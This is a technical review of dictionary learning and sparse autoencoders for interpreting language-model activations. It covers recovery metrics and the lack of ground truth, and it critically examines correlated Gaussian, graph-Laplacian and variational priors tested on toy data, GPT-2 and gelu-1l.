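# Testing structured dictionary-learning priors on language-model activations

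## Dictionary learning, priors and the problem of unknown true features

Dictionary learning is a family of statistical methods that express each data point as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large shared set, called the dictionary. Each direction is called an atom, and the method learns both the atoms and the weights from the data alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts, apply these methods to language models. They hope the atoms will match properties the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog".

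Every method of this kind assumes something about the weights, usually only that few of them are nonzero at once. Structured methods assume more, for instance that some properties tend to occur together or that a property persists from one word to the next. With artificial data, a researcher chooses the true directions beforehand and can therefore check whether the extra assumption helps, but in a language model nobody knows the true directions.

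### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it holds a vector of $d$ numbers, called the activation. A feature is a property that the model represents in the activation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described features in a way that most of this work still uses. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. They could not find a satisfactory definition of "feature" and worked with three candidate definitions.

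If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When every feature was always active, a network with room for two features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, networks represented extra ones, though these interfered with each other somewhat. The experiments used synthetic features because the true features of a real network were unknown.

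*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example that shows why it matters that features are rarely on. It stores two on-off features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, which is 1 when only the first feature is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither or both are on. Errors occur only when both are on. If each feature is on for 5% of tokens, independently, both are on for one token in 400. A readout that clips negative values to zero then explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while no linear readout can explain more than half.

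The general model is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the activation (less a constant offset), the $N$ columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ holds their strengths and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, list the conditions that usually go with it: $N$ is much larger than $d$, no two columns have a large cosine between them, and at most a small number $k$ of the entries of $z$ are nonzero. Researchers see only $x$. They have to estimate $D$ and $z$ together, and without the sparsity of $z$ the problem would have no hope of a unique answer.

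### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that someone trains on a large collection of activations from a model whose own weights stay frozen. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, slightly adapted, an encoder turns the activation into $m$ numbers and a decoder turns those back into an activation:

$$\hat z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\hat z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

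The $m$ entries of $\hat z$ are latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned atoms. A latent may or may not correspond to a feature, which is the reason for keeping the two words apart. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal L = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\hat z),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse. Some variants add a term that revives latents which have stopped firing.

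SAEs commonly enforce sparsity in one of four ways. An L1 SAE sets negative latents to zero and uses the sum of the latents' absolute values as the penalty $S$. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations, so the number kept per activation averages $k$ but can be higher for complex tokens than for simple ones. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, outputs zero below it, and penalises the number of active latents rather than their size. For all four, the average number of active latents per activation is called L0.

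With an L1 penalty, an SAE could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every atom to compensate. To prevent this, either the atoms must have unit length or the penalty must weight each latent by the length of its atom. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the weighted penalty in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

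Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every data point. An SAE's encoder computes the code in a single pass, so the result can be worse than the best code for the same dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed a 512-neuron layer into as many as 131,072 latents. They preferred the weaker encoder partly because they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. The same concern applies to any structured method with a more powerful encoder.

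### The prior inside a flat SAE

A prior is a probability distribution over the unknowns before seeing the data. The L1 loss contains one, and the derivation takes three lines. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Suppose too that each entry of $z$ comes independently from a Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak at zero and falls off as $e^{-\alpha|z_i|}$. By Bayes' rule, for a fixed dictionary,

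$$p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2\Big)\prod_i \exp(-\alpha |z_i|).$$

Take the negative logarithm and multiply by $2\sigma^2$:

$$\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\alpha \sum_i |z_i| + \text{constant}.$$

This is the L1 loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\alpha$. The code that minimises it is therefore the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable code under independent Laplace priors. SAE latents cannot be negative, so strictly the prior is the positive half of a Laplace. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) gives the equivalence for general sparse latent-variable models, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reading to SAEs.

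If the dictionary has a single unit-length atom and the activation has projection $a$ on it, the best latent value is $a - \lambda/2$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a projection of 1.0 gives a latent value of 0.8, and a projection of 0.15 gives 0. The penalty therefore produces exact zeros, but it also makes every active latent too small.

The Laplace prior is not a literal description of how features occur. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) points out that samples from a Laplace distribution are almost never exactly zero, whereas a feature such as "mentions a dog" is absent from most tokens. A faithful prior would be a "spike and slab", which puts a lump of probability at zero. The same work notes that L1 minimisation does not estimate vectors well even when their entries do follow a Laplace distribution. The equivalence between the L1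 penalty and a Laplace prior is still useful because it shows which codes the loss favours.

The product sign matters most here. The penalty is a sum over latents and the training loss is a sum over tokens, so the prior treats all latents and tokens as independent. Consequently, as Mencattini and colleagues prove for image patches, which correspond to tokens in text, shuffling the patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. TopK has no penalty to interpret as a log prior, but it treats every set of $k$ latents alike. BatchTopK links the tokens in a batch through a shared cut-off, regardless of their order. All four common designs are flat SAEs, meaning that they assume sparsity but no relation between latents.

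A flat prior allows latents to fire together but does not reward it. This makes little difference when the activation clearly determines the code. But when superposition leaves two codes that reconstruct the activation equally well at the same penalty, a flat SAE's objective does not distinguish between them, and a better prior could help.

### What structure adds

A structured prior replaces the product of independent priors with a joint prior that makes latents depend on each other. If features correlate, the prior can make some pairs more likely to fire together than their separate rates imply. If features form trees, a "golden retriever" latent should fire only where the "dog" latent does. A prior over time penalizes latents that switch on and off between neighbouring tokens, since the topic of a paragraph lasts longer than any one word. A prior over groups penalizes a block of latents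 as a unit, so its members tend to switch on together. Researchers can build these priors into the loss, the encoder or the architecture.

For vision models, Mencattini and colleagues used a prior that splits the code of each image patch into a part that varies smoothly across neighbouring patches and a part for local departures. On synthetic data, this improved recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 settings. But they generated those data with the same smooth and local parts, so the result only covers the case where the prior matches the data. On activations from DINOv2, a real image model, they report features that line up better with concepts and cover whole regions, with somewhat worse reconstruction. They had no true dictionary for DINOv2, so they could not check whether these were the model's own features.

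### Scoring recovery

A dictionary can reconstruct data well without good recovery, which is the match between its learned atoms or latents and the true features. In an early toy experiment by researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, an autoencoder with too weak an L1 penalty reconstructed the data well but missed the underlying features. When the true directions are available, it is better to compare the learned directions with them directly.

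Take three true features at right angles to one another, and an SAE with three atoms. Atom A points exactly along feature 1. Atom B lies halfway between features 2 and 3, and atom C is a copy of A. The cosines are:

| | Atom A | Atom B | Atom C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS), the score Conjecture used, takes the best cosine for each true feature $g_i$ over all atoms $a_j$ and averages:

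$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(g_i, a_j).$$

Here that is (1 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3, or 0.80. Atom B counts twice, once for each of the features it blurs together.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each atom only one partner. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it from the literature on independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. An exact procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one matching $M$ with the largest total, and the score is

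$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,N)}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(g_i, a_j)|.$$

Atom B can now be matched to only one of features 2 and 3, so the other is matched to a spare copy of feature 1. The score drops to (1 + 0.71 + 0)/3, or 0.57. The gap between the best-cosine and one-to-one averages is usually much smaller. When *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs from different training runs on the small language model Pythia-160M, the best-cosine average was only slightly higher.

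The previous two scores measure directions, whereas F1 measures firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction is closest to its atom. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose each of the three features fires on ten tokens, with no overlap. Latent B fires on all twenty tokens of features 2 and 3, so its precision is 0.5, its recall 1 and its F1 0.67. Latent A fires on six of feature 1's tokens and latent C on the other four. Both have precision 1, but A's recall is only 0.6, even though its atom has a perfect direction, and C's is 0.4. Their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57, and the mean over all three latents is 0.66. Absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific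 latent has taken over its role, lowers recall in a similar way.

None of these numbers means much without a chance level. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that in high dimension the angles between random directions, suitably scaled, follow a normal distribution around 90 degrees. The cosine of two random directions therefore behaves like a standard normal variable divided by $\sqrt d$. The largest of $m$ independent standard normals is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, so the best of $m$ random atoms has a cosine of roughly

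$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

with any given feature. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions this is 0.16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 0.15 as the average best overlap among the true directions of their synthetic benchmark, which has just this size and whose directions they had pushed slightly apart.

The MCC expected by chance is much higher in low dimensions. Song and colleagues compared two SAEs on a toy problem with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where a TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97 and a standard one reached 0.63. The formula is too crude at this size and would give a chance level of 0.83. Under the exact distribution of angles, the best match among 16 random atoms has an expected similarity of about 0.68, and one-to-one matching lowers this to perhaps 0.6, so the standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing.

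The formula also assumes that directions are spread evenly over the sphere. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Random atoms with the same uneven spread can score higher than evenly spread ones, so they are a stricter control. For F1, the chance level is about $2pq/(p+q)$ when a latent fires at random on a fraction $q$ of tokens and the feature is present on a fraction $p$. This is 0.01 when both fractions are 1%, but 0.57 when the latent fires on every token and the feature is present on 40% of them.

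The scores can also differ in whether they penalize missing features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes an oracle that has 4,096 of the 16,384 true directions in that same benchmark, along with their exact strengths. Its MCC and F1 are both 1 by construction, although it lacks three quarters of the features. Its MMCS, averaged over all the true features, would be about 0.35, since the missing ones score at chance. A recovery result needs to be reported with the name of the score, the dictionary width and the number of true features.

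### Three senses of ground truth

In synthetic data, the true features are known because the researcher picks the directions, decides when each fires and adds them up. MMCS, MCC and F1 can therefore all be computed. Such tests can show that reconstruction is a poor measure of feature recovery. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, one BatchTopK SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explained 80% of the variance but had an MMCS of only 0.32. These tests cannot show whether a language model's features correlate, nest or persist as they do in the synthetic data.

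Features can also come from the task. A network trained on chess transcripts must track the board to predict legal moves, and the rules determine the board after each move. A researcher therefore knows on which tokens a property such as "white has a knight on f3" is true, and can compute an F1 score for how well a dictionary feature predicts it. The researcher still doesn't know which direction represents the property, or whether the network represents it at all, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary missed a feature.

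The third sense rests on intervention. If changing the activation along a direction changes the output as expected, the direction plays a causal role. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and the effects fitted their interpretations of the latents. This evidence is about the model itself, which the other two kinds may not be, but it is weaker at identifying the true direction, because a direction that only overlaps the true one will often have some of the same effect. Shi and colleagues therefore treat recovering a direction and showing its causal use as separate levels of evidence, neither of which establishes the other.

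A general language model has no ground truth in any of these senses for its full set of features. Nobody planted the features, because training set the weights. No set of rules lists every property of open-ended text that the model might track, so any list of labels is partial and omits the features no one has thought of. Interventions start from a candidate direction or a pair of contrasting prompts, so they can test a proposed feature but cannot show that the set of proposals is complete. Templeton and colleagues call their collection of features incomplete, even with 34 million latents. The total number of features is also unknown, so no one can calculate what fraction of them a method recovers.

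A full set of true features may not exist in the form $x = Dz$. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues discuss evidence that representations of days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional planes. A list of separate directions fits such circles badly, though that interpretation of the evidence is disputed.

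Researchers have had to use substitute measures. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of success and found none that satisfied them. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that studies of language models commonly compute MMCS against a larger learned dictionary in place of the true one. The score then measures agreement between two learned dictionaries rather than recovery of the true one. Others use proxy metrics, such as how well a few latents predict a labelled property.

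A prior that favors smoothness over time tends to produce smooth latents, and a tree-shaped prior tends to produce trees, whether or not the model's features have that structure. Finding the assumed structure in the latents is therefore poor evidence that the model's features have it.

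## A correlated Gaussian prior, from toy data to a language model

In 2025 Yuxiao Li, Zachary Baker and several colleagues tried to take a structured prior from toy data to a language model. They wanted an SAE whose prior lets latents correlate, hoping this would separate related features more cleanly. The work came out of SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, and appeared as a series of posts called "Feature Geometry & Structured Priors in Sparse Autoencoders", and later as a paper.

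### The variational SAE

Their model starts from the usual picture of an activation, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, and gives the latents a joint Gaussian prior:

$$z \sim \mathcal N(0, C), \qquad x \mid z \sim \mathcal N(Dz, \sigma^2 I).$$

With $m$ latents, $C$ is an $m \times m$ covariance matrix. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the latents are independent and the prior is called isotropic. Nonzero off-diagonal entries make pairs of latents correlate. The group proposed two versions, one with an isotropic $C$ and one with a $C$ learned freely along with the dictionary.

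The loss of a flat SAE scores a single code per activation. A variational autoencoder scores a whole distribution over codes. Its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $s_i^2$ for each latent, and training draws the code at random from the resulting Gaussian, $q(z \mid x)$. For any choice of $q$, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the probability of the data:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb E_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

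The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. Because the noise is Gaussian, $\log p(x\mid z)$ equals $-\|x - Dz\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Flipping the sign and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ turns the bound into a loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_q\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,C)\big), \qquad \beta = 2\sigma^2.$$

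In practice researchers set $\beta$ by hand. Writing $\Sigma$ for the diagonal matrix of the encoder's variances, the KL term is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\big[\mu^\top C^{-1}\mu + \mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}\Sigma) - m + \log\det C - \log\det \Sigma\big].$$

The correlations affect the code mainly through the penalty $\tfrac12\mu^\top C^{-1}\mu$. Take two latents with unit variance and correlation 0.8. The penalty is 0.56 if both have mean 1, and 1.39 if one has mean 1 and the other 0. Under an isotropic prior, the penalties are 1 and 0.5. The correlated prior therefore penalizes the two latents less for firing together than it penalizes one for firing alone.

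Neither version pushes latents to exactly zero, though. In the earlier one-atom example, an L1 penalty turned projections of 1.0 and 0.15 into 0.8 and 0, while a quadratic penalty of the same weight gives 0.71 and 0.11. Because the quadratic penalty shrinks every latent without setting any to zero, a variational SAE needs another source of sparsity.

### Six toy cases

The group first tried this on synthetic data. In each of six cases they drew 10,000 vectors of feature strengths from a Gaussian with a chosen covariance, multiplied them by known directions and added Gaussian noise. The encoder took 32 inputs, passed them through 64 hidden units and returned a mean and a variance for each of 32 latents. They trained for 200 epochs with $\beta = 1$ and used an SAE with an L1 penalty as the baseline.

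| Case | True features | Error, SAE | Error, variational | Active latents, SAE | Active latents, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two at right angles, variances 1 to 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 8 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| 2 | two at 45 degrees, equal variance | 0.020 | 0.014 | 8 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| 3 | three correlated at 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 10 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| 4 | three anti-correlated at −0.8 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 10 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
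| 5 | correlated and anti-correlated groups | 0.028 | 0.020 | 11 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| 6 | a full random correlation matrix | 0.032 | 0.025 | 12 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

The variational model's reconstruction error is 22% to 33% lower. These numbers don't support either of the group's conclusions, which were that variational methods with a structured prior can recover true features where ordinary SAEs struggle, and that a learned covariance beats an isotropic one.

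The table lists only error and the number of active latents, although the group chose the true directions and so could have computed a recovery score such as MMCS or MCC. The variational codes are denser in all six cases, although the group described their sparsity as "comparable or higher". A code with more active latents can usually reconstruct better, which could explain the whole difference in error. Cases 1 and 2 have only two true features, so a dictionary that had found them would need two active latents per data point, but these models used eight and twelve.

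The comparison between priors is also missing. The design called for both an isotropic and a learned covariance, but the results table has only one variational column, with no indication of which prior produced it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

Case 4 cannot be exactly as described, because three variables cannot all correlate with one another at −0.8. With unit variances, their sum would have variance $3 + 6(-0.8) = -1.8$. The lowest possible common correlation is −0.5. Some of the plots refer to anti-correlated pairs, so the group may have used pairs instead.

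A more basic problem is that the feature strengths are Gaussian, so every feature is present on every data point, with a positive or negative sign. The toy data therefore lack the sparsity that superposition depended on in Elhage and colleagues' experiments. The dictionary also has no more atoms than the data have dimensions. Gaussian strengths make it impossible to find the true directions from the data alone.

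### Why a Gaussian prior cannot identify features

Averaging over the latents in the model above gives the distribution of the activations:

$$x \sim \mathcal N\big(0,\; DCD^\top + \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The dictionary and the prior covariance enter only through the product $DCD^\top$. Pick any invertible matrix $A$, and replace $D$ with $DA^{-1}$ and $C$ with $ACA^\top$. The product stays the same:

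$$(DA^{-1})(ACA^\top)(DA^{-1})^\top = DCD^\top.$$

The new model has different atoms but assigns every dataset exactly the same probability as the old one, so more data would not help tell them apart. Roweis and Ghahramani (1999) showed in *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models* that all the structure in the latents' covariance can move into the matrix that maps latents to data, so the covariance can be set to the identity without loss of generality. An isotropic prior with a suitable dictionary therefore fits the data just as well as a correlated prior with any learned $C$. The ambiguity covers every invertible $A$ because a Gaussian remains Gaussian under all of them, as *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) proves.

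Suppose two true features point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Two uncorrelated latents with unit-length atoms $(0.894, 0.447)$ and $(0.447, 0.894)$ can produce the same covariance matrix. The variance of each coordinate is $0.894^2 + 0.447^2 = 1$, and the covariance between the coordinates is $2 \times 0.894 \times 0.447 = 0.8$. But each atom has a cosine of only 0.894 with the nearest true feature, an error of about 27 degrees, because the correlation between the features is now represented by overlap between the atoms. Atoms along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, suitably scaled, also fit perfectly but are further off, with a cosine of 0.71 with both features.

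The variational SAE adds one thing to this picture. Its encoder gives each latent its own variance but no covariances, so the bound on $\log p(x)$ is exact only when the latents are independent given the activation. For that, the matrix $C^{-1} + D^\top D/\sigma^2$ has to be diagonal. The encoder thus breaks some of the ties between equally likely models, but not in favour of the truth. With an isotropic prior the matrix is diagonal only if the atoms are at right angles, and in the example this selects $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the principal axes of the data. With a learned $C$, the true solution has an entry of −2.2 off the diagonal and pays for it. At a noise variance of 0.1 the price is about 0.015 nats per data point, and a continuous family of wrong solutions pays nothing. (Case 1 is an exception of sorts. Its features are uncorrelated, at right angles and of unequal variance, so the principal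 axes happen to be the true directions.)

Fixing $C$ in advance, even at the correct value, does not remove the ambiguity either. Infinitely many matrices $A$ satisfy $ACA^\top = C$, and all of them leave the likelihood unchanged. When $C$ is the identity, they include all rotations, which is the textbook case in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025).

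A non-Gaussian prior does help find the true directions. Suppose only one of the two features is present, with strength 1. With the true atoms the code is $(1, 0)$, and with atoms rotated by 45 degrees it is $(0.71, 0.71)$ up to sign. The sum of squares is 1 for both codes, so a Gaussian prior doesn't distinguish them. The sum of absolute values is 1 for the true atoms and 1.41 for the rotated ones, so an L1 penalty favors the true atoms. Clipping negative latents or keeping only the top $k$ also breaks the symmetry. A correlated covariance can't find the directions by itself, but combined with one of these methods it could still help choose between equally sparse codes.

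### Blocks and graphs

A full covariance matrix for thousands of latents has millions of free entries, so the group's next idea was to measure the structure of features and then build it into $C$. They expected related concepts to cluster, so a table of similarities sorted by category would show blocks of high similarity along the diagonal.

Their evidence came from synthetic embeddings of a family tree. For the relations parent, sibling, spouse, uncle and grandparent, they computed all pairwise cosines and sorted the relations into nuclear family and in-laws. The average cosine was about 0.72 within a block and 0.18 between blocks. After using linear discriminant analysis to remove directions they regarded as distractors, they found three smaller clusters inside the nuclear block. They also predicted the "uncle" embedding as a linear combination of "parent" and "sibling" with a squared error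 of about 1, compared with 7 or more for a random target.

Five relations give only ten pairs. Three of the relations are in one block and two in the other, so the within-block average is taken over only four pairs. Discriminant analysis uses class labels, so some of the clustering may reflect the labels. Above all, these embeddings were synthetic, so the blocks are little evidence about whether a language model's activations have block structure.

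From this the group derived two kinds of prior. A block-diagonal prior sets $C$ to zero between categories and gives latents in the same category a common correlation. The pair with correlation 0.8 above is a block of size two. A graph-Laplacian prior starts from a graph that links similar latents, with a weight $w_{ij}$ on each link. The Laplacian $L$ of the graph is the matrix for which

$$z^\top L z = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2,$$

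so it penalises linked latents for taking different values. The prior then has the inverse covariance

$$C^{-1} \propto L + \epsilon I.$$

The small multiple of the identity is needed because $L$ does not penalize a code whose entries are all equal, so without it the prior would not be a proper distribution. Two latents joined by a link of weight $w$ have correlation $w/(w + \epsilon)$ under the prior, so a link four times as strong as $\epsilon$ reproduces the 0.8. Both kinds of prior are Gaussian, and the argument about $A$ applies to them unchanged.

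### A graph penalty on GPT-2

In *From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025) tried the graph idea on real activations, which they collected by running GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on short children's stories. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that shares one set of latents between layers. Their encoder takes the activation at one layer as input, and their decoder predicts the activation at the next.

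They added a penalty from the graph prior to an ordinary reconstruction loss instead of training a variational model with that prior. If the encoder's variances shrink to zero, the part of the KL term that depends on the code becomes $\tfrac12\mu^\top C^{-1}\mu$, and the penalty is the graph part of this expression. They compared the result with two crosscoders, one with an L1 penalty and one with a KL term towards the isotropic prior.

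| Crosscoder | Variance explained ($R^2$) | Mean activation frequency | Correct among 64 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.940 | 7.2% | 1.29% |
| Graph penalty | 0.935 | 15.3% | 1.34% |
| Isotropic KL | 0.687 | 86.8% | not reported |

The isotropic prior did badly, with most latents on most of the time, as one would expect from a penalty that never produces zeros. Li and colleagues blamed the choice of prior rather than the KL term itself, because the isotropic prior, unlike the graph penalty, ignores which items are similar. But the isotropic prior also pulls every latent towards zero, while the graph penalty only pulls linked latents towards each other. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the fair comparison would be a full KL term with the graph covariance, which they expected to match or beat the graph penalty, but they reported no such run.

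The graph crosscoder explains slightly less variance than the L1 crosscoder, with about twice as many active latents. Li and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion, that a graph penalty can replace L1 as a source of sparsity, because 84.7% of the graph crosscoder's latents were reported as "dead", meaning that they never fire. But that figure is probably the average share of latents that are off at a given moment, because in all three rows the reported share of dead latents equals one minus the mean activation frequency, to within rounding.

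The neighbourhood score measures whether items that are close in the graph have similar codes. On average, 0.86 of the 64 nearest neighbours were correct with the graph penalty and 0.82 without it. The L1 crosscoder scored higher at 256 neighbours, and slightly higher at every size on a score that takes ranking into account. Scoring used the same sentence graph as the training penalty, which favoured the graph crosscoder, yet there was hardly any difference.

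The graph may be one reason. The formula requires links between latents, but the group built the graph from sentence embeddings, connecting each sentence to its 256 nearest neighbours, and did not explain how a link between two sentences becomes a link between two latents. If the penalty compared the codes of similar sentences, it was a prior on how codes vary across inputs, not on correlations between features. It would also have had few neighbouring pairs to compare in each batch, since the group did not arrange the training batches to keep neighbouring sentences together.

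The same post proposes a "ladder" SAE for nested concepts. It stacks several sparse layers, each much narrower than the one before, so that the wide layers can hold fine detail and the narrow ones broad topics. The loss penalizes each level's errors in reconstructing both its own input and the original activation, and each level can have its own graph penalty. Li and colleagues had no results for it yet, but other researchers have since trained several kinds of hierarchical dictionaries.

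### The variational SAE on a language model

In August 2025, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) published the test that the series had been building towards. They trained variational SAEs with 2,048 latents on gelu-1l, a one-layer transformer language model, using the isotropic prior and a fixed variance of 1 for every latent. Since the toy experiments, they had come to expect the random sampling to separate the features by spreading each one over a region that others would have to move away from, and they wrote that "the specific prior used is not as important".

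The KL term alone did not make the codes sparse, so Baker and colleagues combined it with TopK. The combined model reconstructed worse than an ordinary TopK SAE at every $k$ they tried, had many more dead latents and seemed slightly less interpretable, although it did a little better on some downstream scores in the SAEBench test suite. They attributed the failure to the KL term, arguing that it pulls every latent towards zero, so many latents die and the dictionary loses capacity.

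That explanation has not held up. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, went back over the question, and in November 2026 they rewrote the paper around a much more careful set of experiments, mostly with 13 training runs per setting. They begin with what the fixed-variance model actually computes. With all variances at 1 and an isotropic prior, the formula for the KL term collapses to

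$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i^2,$$

an ordinary L2 penalty on the latents. The configuration that they had released also had sampling switched off, so it was a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. When they built that model independently, they could trace every remaining difference to five implementation details, such as the form of the bias and the initial scale of the decoder.

An L2 penalty doesn't encourage features to spread out and, if anything, favors duplicate atoms. Suppose an activation has a component of size $c$ along some direction. The penalty is $c^2$ if one latent carries all of it, but $2(c/2)^2 = c^2/2$ if two latents with the same direction each carry half.

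Reconstruction collapsed with sampling on and learned variances. The plain TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance, while the variational SAE explained about 33% with a small KL weight and about 35% with no KL term. Removing the KL term therefore recovered only 3.9% of the drop, and the sampling accounts for the rest.

The problem comes from adding noise before TopK selects its latents. On a typical token, the 256th-largest latent, the last to be kept, is only slightly larger than the 257th. Even the smallest noise the architecture allowed was 80 to 540 times larger than this gap. Baker and Li ran the same trained model twice on the same token and measured the overlap between the two sets of active latents, defined as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap ranged from 0.075 at high noise to 0.29 at the lowest noise, and two random sets would give 0.067.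 In one model they examined closely, 24% of the selected latents had a mean of exactly zero and were selected only because of the noise.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Variance explained | Overlap of two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 25% | 0.075 |
| 0.223 | 47% | 0.109 |
| 0.082 | 72% | 0.262 |
| 0.050 | 75% | 0.292 |
| none (ordinary TopK) | 90% | – |

BatchTopK behaved much the same. JumpReLU's selection stayed fairly stable, but the number of latents it used drifted from the target. At the highest noise, L0 fell to 122 against a target of 256. Where its sparsity stayed near the target, JumpReLU still explained at most 79% of the variance, against 92% without noise, and the overlap between passes barely changed as reconstruction improved. Scrambled selection therefore explains TopK's failure well, but it doesn't explain all the damage from sampling.

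Across nine fixed-variance settings, those that reconstructed better had more latents that were nearly dead, which is the reverse of what the earlier explanation of dead latents would predict. On a second model, Pythia-70M, only 1,474 of the variational SAE's 8,192 latents were alive, but Baker and Li had trained that SAE without the auxiliary loss that revived dead latents in its baseline. The variational SAE did better than the baseline on one SAEBench score and worse on another, even after Baker and Li cut the baseline down to the same number of latents.

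All of these experiments used the isotropic prior. They are good evidence against putting Gaussian noise before a TopK step, at least on one small model with one dictionary size, but they provide no evidence about correlated latents. The structured variational prior from the start of the series was never tested on a language model.

A direct test would not have been hard to run. At fixed variance with sampling off, a correlated prior with covariance $C$ replaces $\tfrac12\sum_i\mu_i^2$ with $\tfrac12\mu^\top C^{-1}\mu$ in the loss of a TopK SAE. No noise affects which latents are selected, and TopK breaks the symmetry that makes a purely Gaussian model ambiguous. Choosing $C$ is the hard part. The obvious approach is to estimate it from how latents fire together in an existing flat SAE, but if that SAE has blended or split the true features, $C$ will contain the same errors.

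The failure also does not rule out variational training in general. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder in a different way and reports sparser codes without worse reconstruction on data that include language-model activations. It addresses the sparsity and dimension of the code, not correlations between features.

In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues keep the graph but drop the variational inference. They link neurons that tend to be active together and smooth each atom over that graph. This is a prior on the shape of the atoms rather than on which latents fire together. They evaluate the atoms by how well they steer a model towards refusing only harmful requests, which they could do without matching the model's own features.

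The best-controlled result for a Laplacian penalty comes from vision. Mencattini and colleagues' loss combines an L1 penalty with graph terms, so their prior is not purely Gaussian. On synthetic data, they compared their model with an otherwise identical one whose graph weight was zero, a control that the GPT-2 experiment lacked. The graph terms raised F1 in every setting they tried, by up to 6.9 percentage points. Their graph links neighbouring image patches, which can be identified from the image itself, but for a language model's latents, someone would first have to find out which ones belong together.

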